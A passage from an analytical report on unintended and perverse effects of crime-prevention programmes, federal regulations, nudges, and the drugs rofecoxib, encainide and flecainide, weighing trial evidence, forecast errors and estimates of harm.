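| Scared Straight (prison visits for juveniles) | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Second responders (follow-up visits after family violence) | 15 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Boot camps | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 |
| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Early family and parent training | 55 | 21 | 34 | 0 |
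| Mentoring | 20 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| All 15 types | 645 | 232 | 391 | 22 |

Some of the 22 harmful results are probably flukes. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. A programme that does nothing therefore has about a 2.5% chance of looking harmful, and 645 evaluations of such programmes would yield about 16 harmful results. Many of these programmes did work, so chance would produce fewer than 16, but it could still explain a good part of the 22. Welsh and Rocque accept that they cannot rule out chance for types of programme with few harmful results.

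The first three types of programme in the table produced 9 harmful results among 65 effects (14%), compared with 13 among 580 (2.2%) for the other types. Picking out the worst three after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but the difference still suggests that harm is concentrated in a few kinds of programme.

Other features of the studies could have made the programmes look harmful. Only 3 of the 22 were randomised experiments, so in the others the participants may have been more likely than the controls to reoffend from the start. "Harmful" also means worse than whatever the control group received. In some studies of juvenile boot camps, the controls got drug counselling and basic education while the boys in the camps spent more time on physical exercise. Those camps may have been less useful than the alternative without making the boys more likely to reoffend than if they had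 been left alone.

The count also misses some harms. A small study can fail to detect a real increase in offending, and most evaluators follow participants for only six or twelve months. Welsh and Rocque looked only at crime, so a programme that made its participants ill or unemployable would not appear. Fifteen of the 22 harmful results came from dissertations and unpublished government reports, so a search limited to journals and books would have missed them.

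### The Cambridge-Somerville study and Scared Straight

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, the best-known example of a harmful programme, is not among the 22 because none of the 15 reviews covered it. It began in Massachusetts in 1939 and provided boys with counselling and other help. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the participants and published a thirty-year follow-up in 1978. The treated group had done worse than the controls, with higher rates of violence and death according to Welsh and Rocque.

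An evaluator who stopped after a year would have missed this. But late results can also look better than early ones. Three years after a Montréal programme for disruptive boys ended, mothers rated the treated boys as more delinquent, although teachers and the boys themselves did not. Much later follow-ups found no harm. Benefits can also fade. A nurse home-visiting programme reduced delinquency among boys at 15 but not at 19.

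Scared Straight took juveniles, some of whom had never been in trouble, into prisons where violent inmates confronted them with graphic accounts of life inside. The organisers expected fear to deter them from crime. Two of the seven studies found significantly more offending among participants than among controls. The other five also found more offending among participants, but the differences were not significant. If the visits had no effect, each study would be equally likely to find more or less offending among participants, and all seven would find more only once in 128 times (½ to the seventh power). A Campbell review that combined the seven studies concluded that the programme did harm overall. Counting only significant results, as in the table, would have classed five of the seven as showing no effect.

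The programmes ran as planned, so the idea behind them was probably wrong. James Finckenauer, who evaluated the New Jersey version, suggested that some boys came to romanticise the prisoners and that others took the intimidation as a challenge to prove they were not scared. Either would be a reaction effect as defined earlier, because the boys would not have responded as the designers expected.

### Whether grouped delinquents train one another

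McCord had a more general explanation for why some programmes increase crime. Young people learn from each other what will earn respect, so a programme that puts serious delinquents together with minor ones gives the minor ones new people to imitate and impress. Criminologists call this deviancy training. It too is a reaction effect, because the counselling or lessons might work well if the participants did not influence one another.

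Some direct evidence supports the idea that grouping young people together in programmes can do harm. Researchers who observed nearly 400 activities in an after-school programme found that other children often reacted approvingly to bad behaviour, especially when an activity had little structure. All four harmful juvenile programmes that Welsh and Rocque could classify took place in groups, but so do many effective ones, so this pattern would be likely even if grouping did no harm. Critics add that delinquent teenagers already spend far more time together outside a programme than the few hours a week they spend in it.

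Deviancy training also explains harm to adults less well, and most of the 22 studies were of adults. Five of the 15 harmful adult programmes that Welsh and Rocque classified treated people individually, so participants could hardly have trained one another. Other mechanisms could produce the same result. For example, placing a boy in a programme for delinquents labels him as one, and he may then behave like one or others may treat him like one. Deviancy training probably occurs in loosely run youth groups, but nobody has shown that it causes most of the harm.

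### How forecasts for regulations compared with outcomes

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations in advance, so these regulations have written forecasts, which most social programmes lack. Few agencies go back to check them. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, collected nine case studies that compared forecasts with later estimates, with 34 comparisons across 24 environmental regulations. He called a forecast accurate if it fell within about 25% of the later estimate.

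The US Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) applied a similar standard to 47 rules issued between 1975 and 1996, on subjects including workplace safety, cars, pesticides and air pollution.

| Review | Quantity forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgenstern | Costs | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Morgenstern | Benefits or effectiveness | 6 | 10 | 6 |
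| Office of Management and Budget | Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Benefits relative to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 |

Morgenstern sees a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, and warns against drawing statistical conclusions from so few cases. His 12 cost comparisons come from only five studies, three of which found overestimates and two underestimates. A study of five household appliances supplied five of the ten cost overestimates, and a study of a water treatment fund in four states supplied another four.

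The benefit forecasts in the 2005 review were also less accurate than they look. Thirteen of the rules banned or restricted pesticides, and the Office of Management and Budget measured their benefit by the amount of pesticide no longer in use. A ban ends use by definition unless someone relaxes it. Of the 26 benefit forecasts for other rules, 6 were accurate, 18 were too high and 2 were too low.

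An article from the Cato Institute, which is sceptical of regulation, concludes that agencies tend to inflate benefits and "low-ball" costs. The claim about benefits fits the 2005 review well and Morgenstern's cases more weakly. The claim about costs fits neither, since both contain more overestimates of cost than underestimates.

The errors varied widely even within a single regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued one rule to cut both air and water pollution from pulp and paper mills. Chloroform emissions fell almost exactly as forecast. Emissions of other volatile compounds fell by about half the forecast amount, and researchers found no significant fall in fine particles.

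The Renewable Fuel Standard was at the other extreme. It requires fuel companies to blend biofuels into petrol and diesel or buy credits from companies that have. In 2013 and 2014 the price of these credits rose to as much as 15 times the EPA's estimate of the cost. The credit price is an upper bound on the cost, and speculation probably inflated the peak, but average prices were also far above the estimate. Prices fell after the EPA announced that it would require less biofuel, an example of a corrective reaction.

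Some of the largest forecasting errors in the 2005 review were overestimates. The EPA's forecast of what losing one pesticide would cost strawberry growers was 24 times the later estimate. The extra brake light in the rear window of American cars brought an eighth of the forecast benefit at twice the forecast cost. Its ratio of benefits to costs was therefore a sixteenth of what regulators had expected, though the light was still very good value.

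Even a large forecasting error may leave a decision unchanged. Hahn, Litan and Malik (2005), in *An Analysis of the Eighth Government Report on the Costs and Benefits*, found that 88 of 111 major rules had forecast benefits greater than their forecast costs. The number fell to 68 when they used the lowest benefit estimates and the highest cost estimates. According to the Office of Management and Budget, the forecast benefits of major rules from 1992 to 2004 totalled more than three times the costs. If the true benefits were only half as large, they would still exceed the costs, though a few clean-air rules account for much of the total benefit.

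### What caused the errors

Most of the errors that these reviews explain had little to do with people reacting to the rules. Agencies often started from outdated figures. Firms had already cut some of their pollution because of state requirements or voluntary programmes, so the new rule required smaller cuts and cost less than expected. The EPA did not allow for delays in developing advanced biofuels and the equipment to distribute them. The Department of Energy was too pessimistic about technology, and efficient appliances were cheaper and better than it had forecast.

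Forecasts for workplace safety rules can be wrong because they start from a bad figure. According to the Cato Institute article, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) forecast that a rule on electrical work would prevent 97 of 235 deaths a year. Researchers who later examined the data found only about 135 such deaths a year before the rule. OSHA had often doubled the official counts to allow for unreported deaths. It also expected a rule on scaffolding to prevent about 42 deaths a year, but annual deaths fell by only four between 1996 and 2002.

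The reactions of those affected do appear in a few cases. Americans seem to have rushed to buy air conditioners in the year before a stricter efficiency standard raised prices. Sales then fell by 26%, compared with the 2% the Department of Energy had expected, so older models stayed in use for longer. Landowners who expect the government to designate their land as habitat for an endangered species have a reason to build on it first. Researchers found some signs of this, but not enough to change the average rate of development. Both reactions happen before a rule takes effect, so a comparison that starts on that day will be misleading.

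The later estimates are uncertain too, because nobody observes what would have happened without the rule. OSHA forecast that a rule on repetitive strain and similar injuries would reduce them from about 647,000 a year to 517,000 after ten years. Congress overturned the rule in 2001 before it took effect, yet by 2003 the number had fallen to about 435,000. If the rule had survived, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look very successful. The Office of Management and Budget treated the decline as strong evidence that the rule would have been counterproductive, but the rule might instead have added to the decline or made no difference.

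### Why selection makes forecasts look too good

Forecasts for public investment seem to be worse than those for regulation. Flyvbjerg and Bester found in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) that planners overestimated the benefit-cost ratio by an average of 50% to 200%, depending on the type of investment. On those figures, a project expected to return $2 for every dollar spent would return between 67 cents and $1.33. Individual forecasts were often much less accurate than these averages.

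In regulation, errors in forecast costs and benefits may cancel out. OSHA overestimated both the costs and the benefits of its cotton dust rule for textile mills by about a factor of five, so its estimate of their ratio was roughly right. When an investment has higher costs and fewer users than planned, however, both errors make the ratio of benefits to costs worse than forecast.

Flyvbjerg and Bester attribute the problem to a deep-rooted human bias, but selection can produce some of it even when every forecaster is unbiased. Suppose that two projects would each return $1.50 per dollar, that each forecast is equally likely to be $1 or $2, and that the government funds the project with the higher forecast. There is a three in four chance that at least one forecast is $2, so the average forecast for the funded project is $1.75, which is 17% too high. With ten candidates, the average would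 be almost $2, or 33% too high, because at least one project is more likely to get a high forecast by luck.

Selection also explains most of the difference between the effects of nudges reported in academic journals and those found in trials run for governments. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in journals with 126 randomised trials on 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", which test such measures for governments. The average nudge raised take-up, the share of people who did what it encouraged, by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. An official who had used the journal average as a forecast would have had a forecast ratio of 0.16.

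Nudges achieve less when governments use them on large populations than in published trials, largely because the published trials overstate their effects. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small trials, accounts for about 70% of the gap, and differences between the nudges for most of the rest. That leaves little to be explained by nudges wearing off or provoking resistance. Journals prefer to publish trials that find a significant increase, and when those trials are small, they can greatly overstate the effect. Suppose that a nudge really raises take-up by 1.4 points and that a small trial measures this with a standard error of 4 points. The result is significant only if it is at least 7.8 points from zero, so every such trial that finds a significant increase overstates the effect more than fivefold.

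### Averages and extremes

Forecasts for a set of rules can be right on average and still include alarmingly frequent or large errors. A budget planner wants to know the average, but someone worried about disasters wants to know how often a forecast is badly wrong, and by how much.

An agency that overestimates most costs can look cautious even when its rules cost more in total than it forecast. For example, an agency might forecast a cost of $100 million for each of 100 rules. Ninety-nine then cost $90 million each, and one costs $1.5 billion, the same 15-fold error as the peak in fuel credit prices. The agency overestimated the cost of 99% of the rules, but the total is $10.41 billion, more than the $10 billion forecast. The one underestimate outweighs the 99 overestimates because a cost can be many times its forecast but cannot fall below zero.

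Sorting forecasts into "too high", "too low" and "accurate" doesn't show how large the errors were. The fuel standard counts as one underestimate in Morgenstern's tally, and an error of 30% would have counted the same.

Small reviews, like small drug trials, can miss rare disasters. By the rule of three, if a random sample of 47 rules included no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Real samples are also not random. The 2005 review used whatever studies existed, and its 47 rules were a small fraction of those issued. Morgenstern's project chose most of its cases from researchers' proposals, after a plan to examine whole classes of regulation failed for lack of data. Researchers may prefer rules they expect to yield an interesting result, or avoid those whose effects are hard to measure.

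### Effects that nobody forecast

Reviews of this kind compare forecasts with outcomes, so they omit any effect that nobody forecast, however large it was. The 2005 review, for example, left out the indirect costs of regulation.

In the study of appliance standards, front-loading washing machines were cheaper and more efficient than the Department of Energy had forecast. But many of them grew mould, and a class-action settlement later compensated people who had bought machines made between 2001 and 2010. The study's quality measures came largely from laboratory tests by *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine, which would not necessarily reveal mould that develops after months of use at home.

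A much more serious example comes from the EPA's programme against acid rain, which let power plants buy and sell permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Trading was supposed to reduce costs without changing total emissions. But permits moved from plants west of the Mississippi to plants in the more crowded east, where more people breathed the pollution. Researchers estimated that in 2002 the damage to health was several billion dollars greater than it would have been if each plant had kept to its own allocation. They studied only that year and compared two ways of limiting emissions, so the result does not imply that the programme as a whole did harm. In this report's terms, this is an example of wider reach, because the plants traded as intended but the effects fell on places that the designers had not considered separately. The researchers found the effect only because they had a model of where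 the pollution went and who lived there.

### Whether unintended effects should be expected to be bad

Hirschman thought that perverse effects occur only occasionally and that many side effects are welcome. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected to both points in *Power Without Knowledge*, which the free-market economics site Econlib discusses at length. Friedman argued that a tally of successes and failures cannot settle the matter, because critics of government doubt that anyone can compile one reliably. He also argued that the mere possibility of good side effects does not justify a policy, because an official who does not know whether they will be good or bad is only hoping for good ones.

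In Econlib's *A second order examination of unintended consequences* (2024), Kevin Corcoran argues that unanticipated effects are much more likely to be bad than good. He imagines being locked in a medical warehouse with a very sick stranger. Some of the drugs might help, but he is not a doctor, and any he picked would probably do harm because there are far more ways to damage a body than to heal it. Corcoran thinks the same is true of any complex system, including a society. He allows that governments understand a few basic measures, such as protecting property and prohibiting violence, which he compares to first aid. In *Unintended consequences applied*, he compares markets to an ecosystem that nobody understands well enough to steer.

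The argument has some mathematical basis. Suppose that welfare equals −(x − 10)², which is highest when the quantity x is 10. Currently x is 6 and welfare is −16. A policy has a side effect that moves x by 1, with equal chances of up and down. Welfare becomes −9 or −25, which averages −17, an expected loss of 1. If the side effect moves x by 3 instead, welfare becomes −1 or −49, which averages −25, an expected loss of 9. The expected loss grows with the square of the change, so random changes do harm on average, and large ones do much more.

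But in this example the side effect still helps half the time, and small side effects do little harm. A change usually does harm when it disturbs many things at once in a system that already works well, as a random drug does in a healthy body. Whether a society resembles such a system depends on the society and the problem. Officials can also test a measure first, copy one that worked elsewhere, or reverse course, as the EPA did with biofuels, whereas the argument assumes that they choose blindly.

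The crime prevention studies provide a partial test of Corcoran's argument, because critics often say that social programmes rest on poor theories of human behaviour. If such programmes were like drugs picked at random, harmful results should outnumber beneficial ones, but Welsh and Rocque's sample had more than ten beneficial results for every harmful one. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Corcoran quotes, makes a weaker claim, that almost all of policymakers' remedies are either ineffectual or harmful. The results fit this claim better, although "almost all" is too strong. In the sample, 64% of results were ineffectual or harmful, and nearly all of these were ineffectual. Scared Straight and boot camps had the worst results and also the weakest theories behind them, which supports a narrower version of Corcoran's argument, that ignorance of the mechanism raises the risk of harm.

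These figures measure changes in crime, which the programmes were trying to reduce. Corcoran's claim is about all the other effects, which nobody has counted for a representative group of policies. The closest count is in the study of GLP-1 drugs described earlier, which found more apparent benefits than apparent harms, but those drugs had already passed trials. Any count for policies would face a further bias because people tend to claim that they planned an unplanned effect when it is good, as one Econlib reader pointed out from experience of running organisations.

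## Rofecoxib and two heart rhythm drugs

The painkiller rofecoxib spared the stomach, and the heart rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats, as intended. But rofecoxib also caused heart attacks, and the heart rhythm drugs killed some of the patients they were meant to protect. Both harms appeared in double-blind trials, so the drugs caused them directly.

### What rofecoxib was meant to spare

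Merck began selling rofecoxib in 1999, under the name Vioxx, as an arthritis painkiller that would be easier on the stomach. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, can cause ulcers and bleeding. Each year these complications put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and kill 16,500, according to an estimate cited in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000).

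The older drugs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 is always active, and its products protect the stomach lining and help blood to clot. Cells make COX-2 at sites of inflammation, where its products cause pain and swelling. A drug that blocked only COX-2 should therefore relieve pain without harming the stomach.

But COX-2 is also the body's main source of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and stops platelets from clumping. COX-1 produces thromboxane, which has the opposite effects. Naproxen acts on both enzymes, whereas rofecoxib reduces prostacyclin without reducing thromboxane, which could make clots, and therefore heart attacks and strokes, more likely. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since according to *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, researchers still do not fully understand how COX-2 protects the heart and circulation.

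### The VIGOR trial

In Merck's VIGOR trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or rofecoxib. The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest approved for long-term use. The median follow-up was nine months. The two drugs relieved arthritis equally well, and patients on rofecoxib had about half as many ulcers, bleeds and other stomach complications. But 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

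Those percentages represented 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, but the article left out heart attacks in three more patients on rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by editors of the journal that published the trial, stated that at least two of the article's authors knew of the three cases four and a half months before publication. Merck replied that the cases had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. Including them makes the count 20 to 4, a fivefold difference with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.

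Bombardier and colleagues presented the result as a reduction in heart attacks on naproxen rather than an increase on rofecoxib. Naproxen does inhibit platelets, and the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug was responsible for the difference. But if rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks. Later research on naproxen users found no such protection.

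The article also reported that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients who had a history of heart disease or stroke and should have been taking aspirin. Among the other patients, it reported no significant difference between the drugs. All three omitted cases were in this second group, and including them raises the count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. This difference is still just short of statistical significance, but with so few cases, a real threefold increase in risk could easily fail to reach it.

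### The APPROVe trial

The APPROVe trial, which began in 2000, settled the question because it compared rofecoxib with a placebo. It tested whether the drug prevented polyps in the large bowel, and 2,586 people took either a placebo or rofecoxib at the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported that 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events. The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

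| Trial | Outcome | Rofecoxib, per 100 patient-years | Comparison group, per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR (against naproxen) | All confirmed stomach events | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| VIGOR | Serious stomach complications | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| VIGOR | Heart attacks, including the three omitted | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| APPROVe (against placebo) | All clotting events | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| APPROVe | Heart events only | 1.01 | 0.36 |

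Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, which would mean that the many people who took the drug for a few weeks faced no extra risk. In the first half of the trial there were 22 events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo, and in the second half there were 24 and 6. However, the gap widened mainly because the placebo group's rate fell, from 1.13 to 0.38 per 100 patient-years, while the rofecoxib group's rate rose only from 1.33 to 1.71. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), covered a longer follow-up and found that the relative risk did not change substantially over time.

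### How many Americans rofecoxib harmed

The best-known estimate comes from *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005). David Graham, who worked on drug safety at the FDA, and his colleagues studied the records of 1.4 million Californians who had taken anti-inflammatory drugs. Current users of rofecoxib had 59% higher odds of serious heart disease than users of celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug. The team estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States.

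The method multiplies a risk per user by the amount of use:

extra cases = years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

Graham and colleagues took their relative risks from Merck's trials, using 2 for the standard dose, from APPROVe, and 5 for the high dose, from VIGOR. High doses made up 17.6% of prescriptions, so the relative risk minus 1 averaged 0.824 × 1 + 0.176 × 4, or about 1.53. They took background rates of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years from other studies. Multiplying these by 1.53 gives 12 to 19 extra cases per 1,000 person-years. Their totals imply about 7.3 million person-years of use, or 25 days for each of the 106.7 million prescriptions that American pharmacies dispensed.

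The estimate depends heavily on the relative risks. The high dose contributes almost half the cases, but its relative risk of 5 is based on only 24 heart attacks and on the assumption that naproxen gave no protection. The team's own Californian data gave lower relative risks of 1.23 for the standard dose and 3.00 for the high dose when they compared current rofecoxib users with people who had stopped taking anti-inflammatory drugs, though the high-dose figure came from only ten patients with heart disease.

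The background rates may also be too high for many users. APPROVe's placebo group, whose average age was 59, had only 3.6 heart events per 1,000 patient-years.

A recent British study, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), found an even smaller risk. It compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who did not, and found an 18% higher risk among current users than among past users. When it compared patients' use of the drug just before the event with their own earlier use, the increase was 83%. The second method removes lasting differences between patients, such as smoking habits. But it can exaggerate the risk if more people take the drug each year, because patients will then be more likely to be on it just before an event than earlier,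 even if it is harmless.

The table applies some of these risks to the same 7.3 million person-years. The last three rows are rough recalculations, and the British study counted a wider set of illnesses.

| Source of the risk | Extra cases in the United States |
|---|---|
| Merck's trials, as Graham and colleagues used them | 88,000–140,000 |
| Graham and colleagues' Californian data | 31,000–49,000 |
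| Extra heart events per patient-year in APPROVe | about 47,000 |
| Moslemzadeh and colleagues' lower estimate | 10,000–16,000 |

Graham and colleagues' study was controversial for other reasons too. The FDA posted a preliminary version on its website in November 2004, and the authors later revised it because they had misapplied their enrolment criteria. The study lacked data on smoking and aspirin use, although a telephone survey of 817 people suggested that these differed little between users of different drugs.

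Estimates of deaths are weaker than estimates of cases. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* credits Graham and colleagues with an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 deaths, but their article does not contain it. It probably comes from multiplying their case totals by 44%, a national fatality rate that they mention. In their Californian data, 27% of cases were fatal, which would give 24,000 to 38,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the toll at about 10,000. Neither APPROVe nor VIGOR found a clear difference in deaths. APPROVe had 10 in each group, and 0.2% of patients in each VIGOR group died of cardiovascular causes. Both trials were too small to rule out an increase, so the number of American deaths could be from a few thousand to several tens of thousands.

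Moslemzadeh and colleagues also mention a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, which is 16 per 1,000 multiplied by 80 million users. This is almost certainly too high, because the 16 per 1,000 comes from APPROVe, whose patients took rofecoxib every day for an average of 2.4 years. Most ordinary users probably took it for much less time. The Californian patients who developed heart disease while taking it had used it for an average of under four months.

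### Comparing the harm with the benefit

Rofecoxib's benefit over naproxen was that it caused less stomach damage, since it relieved pain no better. In VIGOR, for every 1,000 patient-years, rofecoxib prevented about 8 serious stomach complications and added about 6 heart attacks, a harm-to-benefit ratio of roughly 0.7. The ratio is about 0.9 if the harm is instead taken from APPROVe, which found 7 extra clotting events per 1,000 patient-years. If the benefit covers all confirmed stomach events prevented, including ulcers that did not bleed, the ratio in VIGOR falls to 0.25.

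These ratios give a heart attack and a bleeding ulcer equal weight. Anyone who thinks a heart attack is twice as bad would double the ratios. The harm would then exceed the benefit if only serious complications count.

The ratio also depends on who takes the drug. VIGOR's patients were at fairly high risk of stomach trouble, since more than half took steroids and the trial excluded people who needed strong stomach-protecting drugs. In patients with a quarter of that stomach risk but the same extra heart risk, rofecoxib would prevent 2 serious complications per 1,000 patient-years instead of 8, and the ratio would be about 3. The Manila Times (2005) reported a study suggesting that many of the people harmed may not have needed the drug.

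Merck's advertising helped spread rofecoxib to such patients. Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, wrote that hundreds of thousands of people sought and received prescriptions after seeing television advertisements. Heinley (2006), responding for Merck in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, wrote that the company's marketing had given balanced and accurate information about benefits and risks. Advertising increased the number of people exposed to the drug and probably lowered its average benefit, though it did not change the drug's effect on the blood.

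### Whether the harm was unanticipated

*What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports that some Merck scientists suspected the danger before rofecoxib went on sale. From early in its development, they worried that it might upset the balance between prostacyclin and thromboxane. A Merck-sponsored study in 1996–97 found that rofecoxib roughly halved the traces of prostacyclin in volunteers' urine. Merck officials then persuaded the academic authors to soften their account of this finding. Krumholz and colleagues learned of these events from court documents while assisting people suing the company, but the urine results do not depend on their interpretation.

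Merck also had outside committees reviewing possible clotting events in its rofecoxib trials from 1998. The FDA's original reviewers called for more studies of the risk. *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, in The Pink Sheet Daily, reports that they found too few events to reach meaningful conclusions, which is the limitation of small trials described earlier.

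VIGOR's designers foresaw that patients on the older drugs might have fewer clots. They arranged for committees to review such events for a later analysis combining several trials, but planned no separate analysis within VIGOR. In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol (2004) goes too far in writing that the design had not anticipated cardiovascular harm, though he is right that the trial was poorly suited to measuring it.

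Those who discounted the warnings had some reasons. COX-2 is present in the fatty plaques that narrow arteries, so some researchers hoped blocking it would prevent heart disease. An analysis of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. But the trials covered only about 14,000 patient-years, an average of six months per patient.

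Before VIGOR, people at Merck and the FDA had anticipated that rofecoxib might cause clots, but most of them seem to have underestimated how likely and how large the effect would be. The later harm is harder to call unanticipated. The FDA had the VIGOR results by June 2000, its advisers discussed them in February 2001, and the label gained a warning in April 2002. About four-fifths of the drug's time on the American market came after the FDA received the results. Berman (2021) argues from internal e-mails that Merck knew of the increased risk while it was promoting the drug. Even someone who sincerely believed that naproxen explained the result had to recognise that rofecoxib might be the cause instead.

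Doctors' records could have provided an earlier answer. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found that British data showed a significant association within two or three years of the drug's launch, depending on the method. But they knew which drug and illness to examine. A regulator watching hundreds of drugs for many illnesses would have had to separate this signal from many false alarms.

### Why doctors suppressed irregular heartbeats

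A heart attack can scar the heart muscle and disturb its electrical signals. Many survivors have ventricular extra beats, in which one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts before it has filled. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors concluded that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives.

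Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats very well by blocking the sodium channels that carry electrical signals through heart muscle. Researchers could show this with a few patients wearing heart monitors, whereas testing whether the drugs saved lives required hundreds of patients and many months. They therefore used the number of extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure for survival. *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research* (McCredie and Scales, 2016) describes the usual sequence, in which early studies use substitute measures and larger trials then measure survival. Doctors prescribed these drugs to heart attack survivors before anyone had completed the larger trials.

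There was some warning about the heart rhythm drugs too. The FDA approved flecainide in the mid-1980s for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a more dangerous rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. Doctors therefore knew that flecainide could cause rhythm disturbances as well as treat them, but expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused.

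### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra beats prevented sudden death. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that the trial admitted patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour and, in most cases, had a weakened heart. Patients first took the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats were suppressed went on to the blinded comparison with placebo. The substitute measure, suppression of extra beats, therefore predicted that every patient in the comparison would benefit.

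The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989, after an interim analysis found more deaths on the drugs. Their full report in 1991 covered 1,498 patients over an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, 63 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Most of the difference came from deaths and cardiac arrests due to abnormal rhythms (43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo). In 1992, a continuation of the trial with a third drug, moricizine, also stopped early because of excess deaths.

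The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. They were meant to reduce deaths but increased them, so the treatment backfired in the sense used earlier, and the harm-to-benefit ratio has no useful value. If doctors had expected the drugs to prevent a quarter of the deaths seen on placebo, or 0.9 per 100 patients, the forecast ratio would have been between −5 and −6.

### What the substitute measure missed

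A drug's effect on deaths has two parts:

change in deaths = change through extra beats + change through everything else the drug does

Counting extra beats gives information only about the first part, and even that may be misleading. If extra beats are merely a sign of a badly damaged heart, removing them will not prevent deaths. The second part was large and harmful. Blocking sodium channels slows the electrical signal, and in muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slow signal can start to circulate and set off a fatal rhythm.

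A small British trial had shown the same pattern years earlier with a related drug, lorcainide. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that at week six, severe rhythm disturbances affected 8% of the patients tested on lorcainide and 38% of those tested on placebo. But 9 of the 48 people given lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 given placebo. The comparison of heart rhythms left out patients who had died or dropped out, including half the lorcainide group. The researchers said that the drug was effective against arrhythmias and that they had not designed the trial to study survival.

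The researchers ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993. They had attributed the difference in deaths to chance, and later acknowledged that publishing sooner might have given an early warning. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, but one small trial could not have shown conclusively that the drug caused it.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the rhythm drugs to show that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. Another philosopher, Bennett Holman, replies that the case is an example of massive bias from industry sponsorship, which makes it a poor test of mechanistic reasoning. Both could be partly right. Companies had good commercial reasons to promote the substitute measure, but the measure would have been misleading whoever paid for the research. Measuring survival can also show that doctors have been too cautious. Doctors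 once avoided giving beta-blockers to people with heart failure because the drugs weaken the heartbeat, but, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* notes, unexpected trial results led to their widespread use.

### How many people the rhythm drugs killed

The most often repeated estimates of the death toll are much less reliable than the trial. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* states that drugs of this class probably killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. In CAST, the drugs added 4.8 deaths per 100 patients over ten months, or about 58 per 1,000 patient-years. At that rate, they would cause about 5,800 deaths a year if 100,000 people like CAST's patients were taking them at any one time, and 50,000 only if more than 850,000 were. The class also includes older drugs that CAST did not test, and many people took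 these drugs for other conditions.

The risk per patient does not apply to everyone who takes flecainide. Doctors still prescribe it for rhythm disorders that start in the upper part of the heart, in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a comparison in which 236 such patients on flecainide survived about as long over six years as 154 patients from a specialist clinic, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate increase in deaths.

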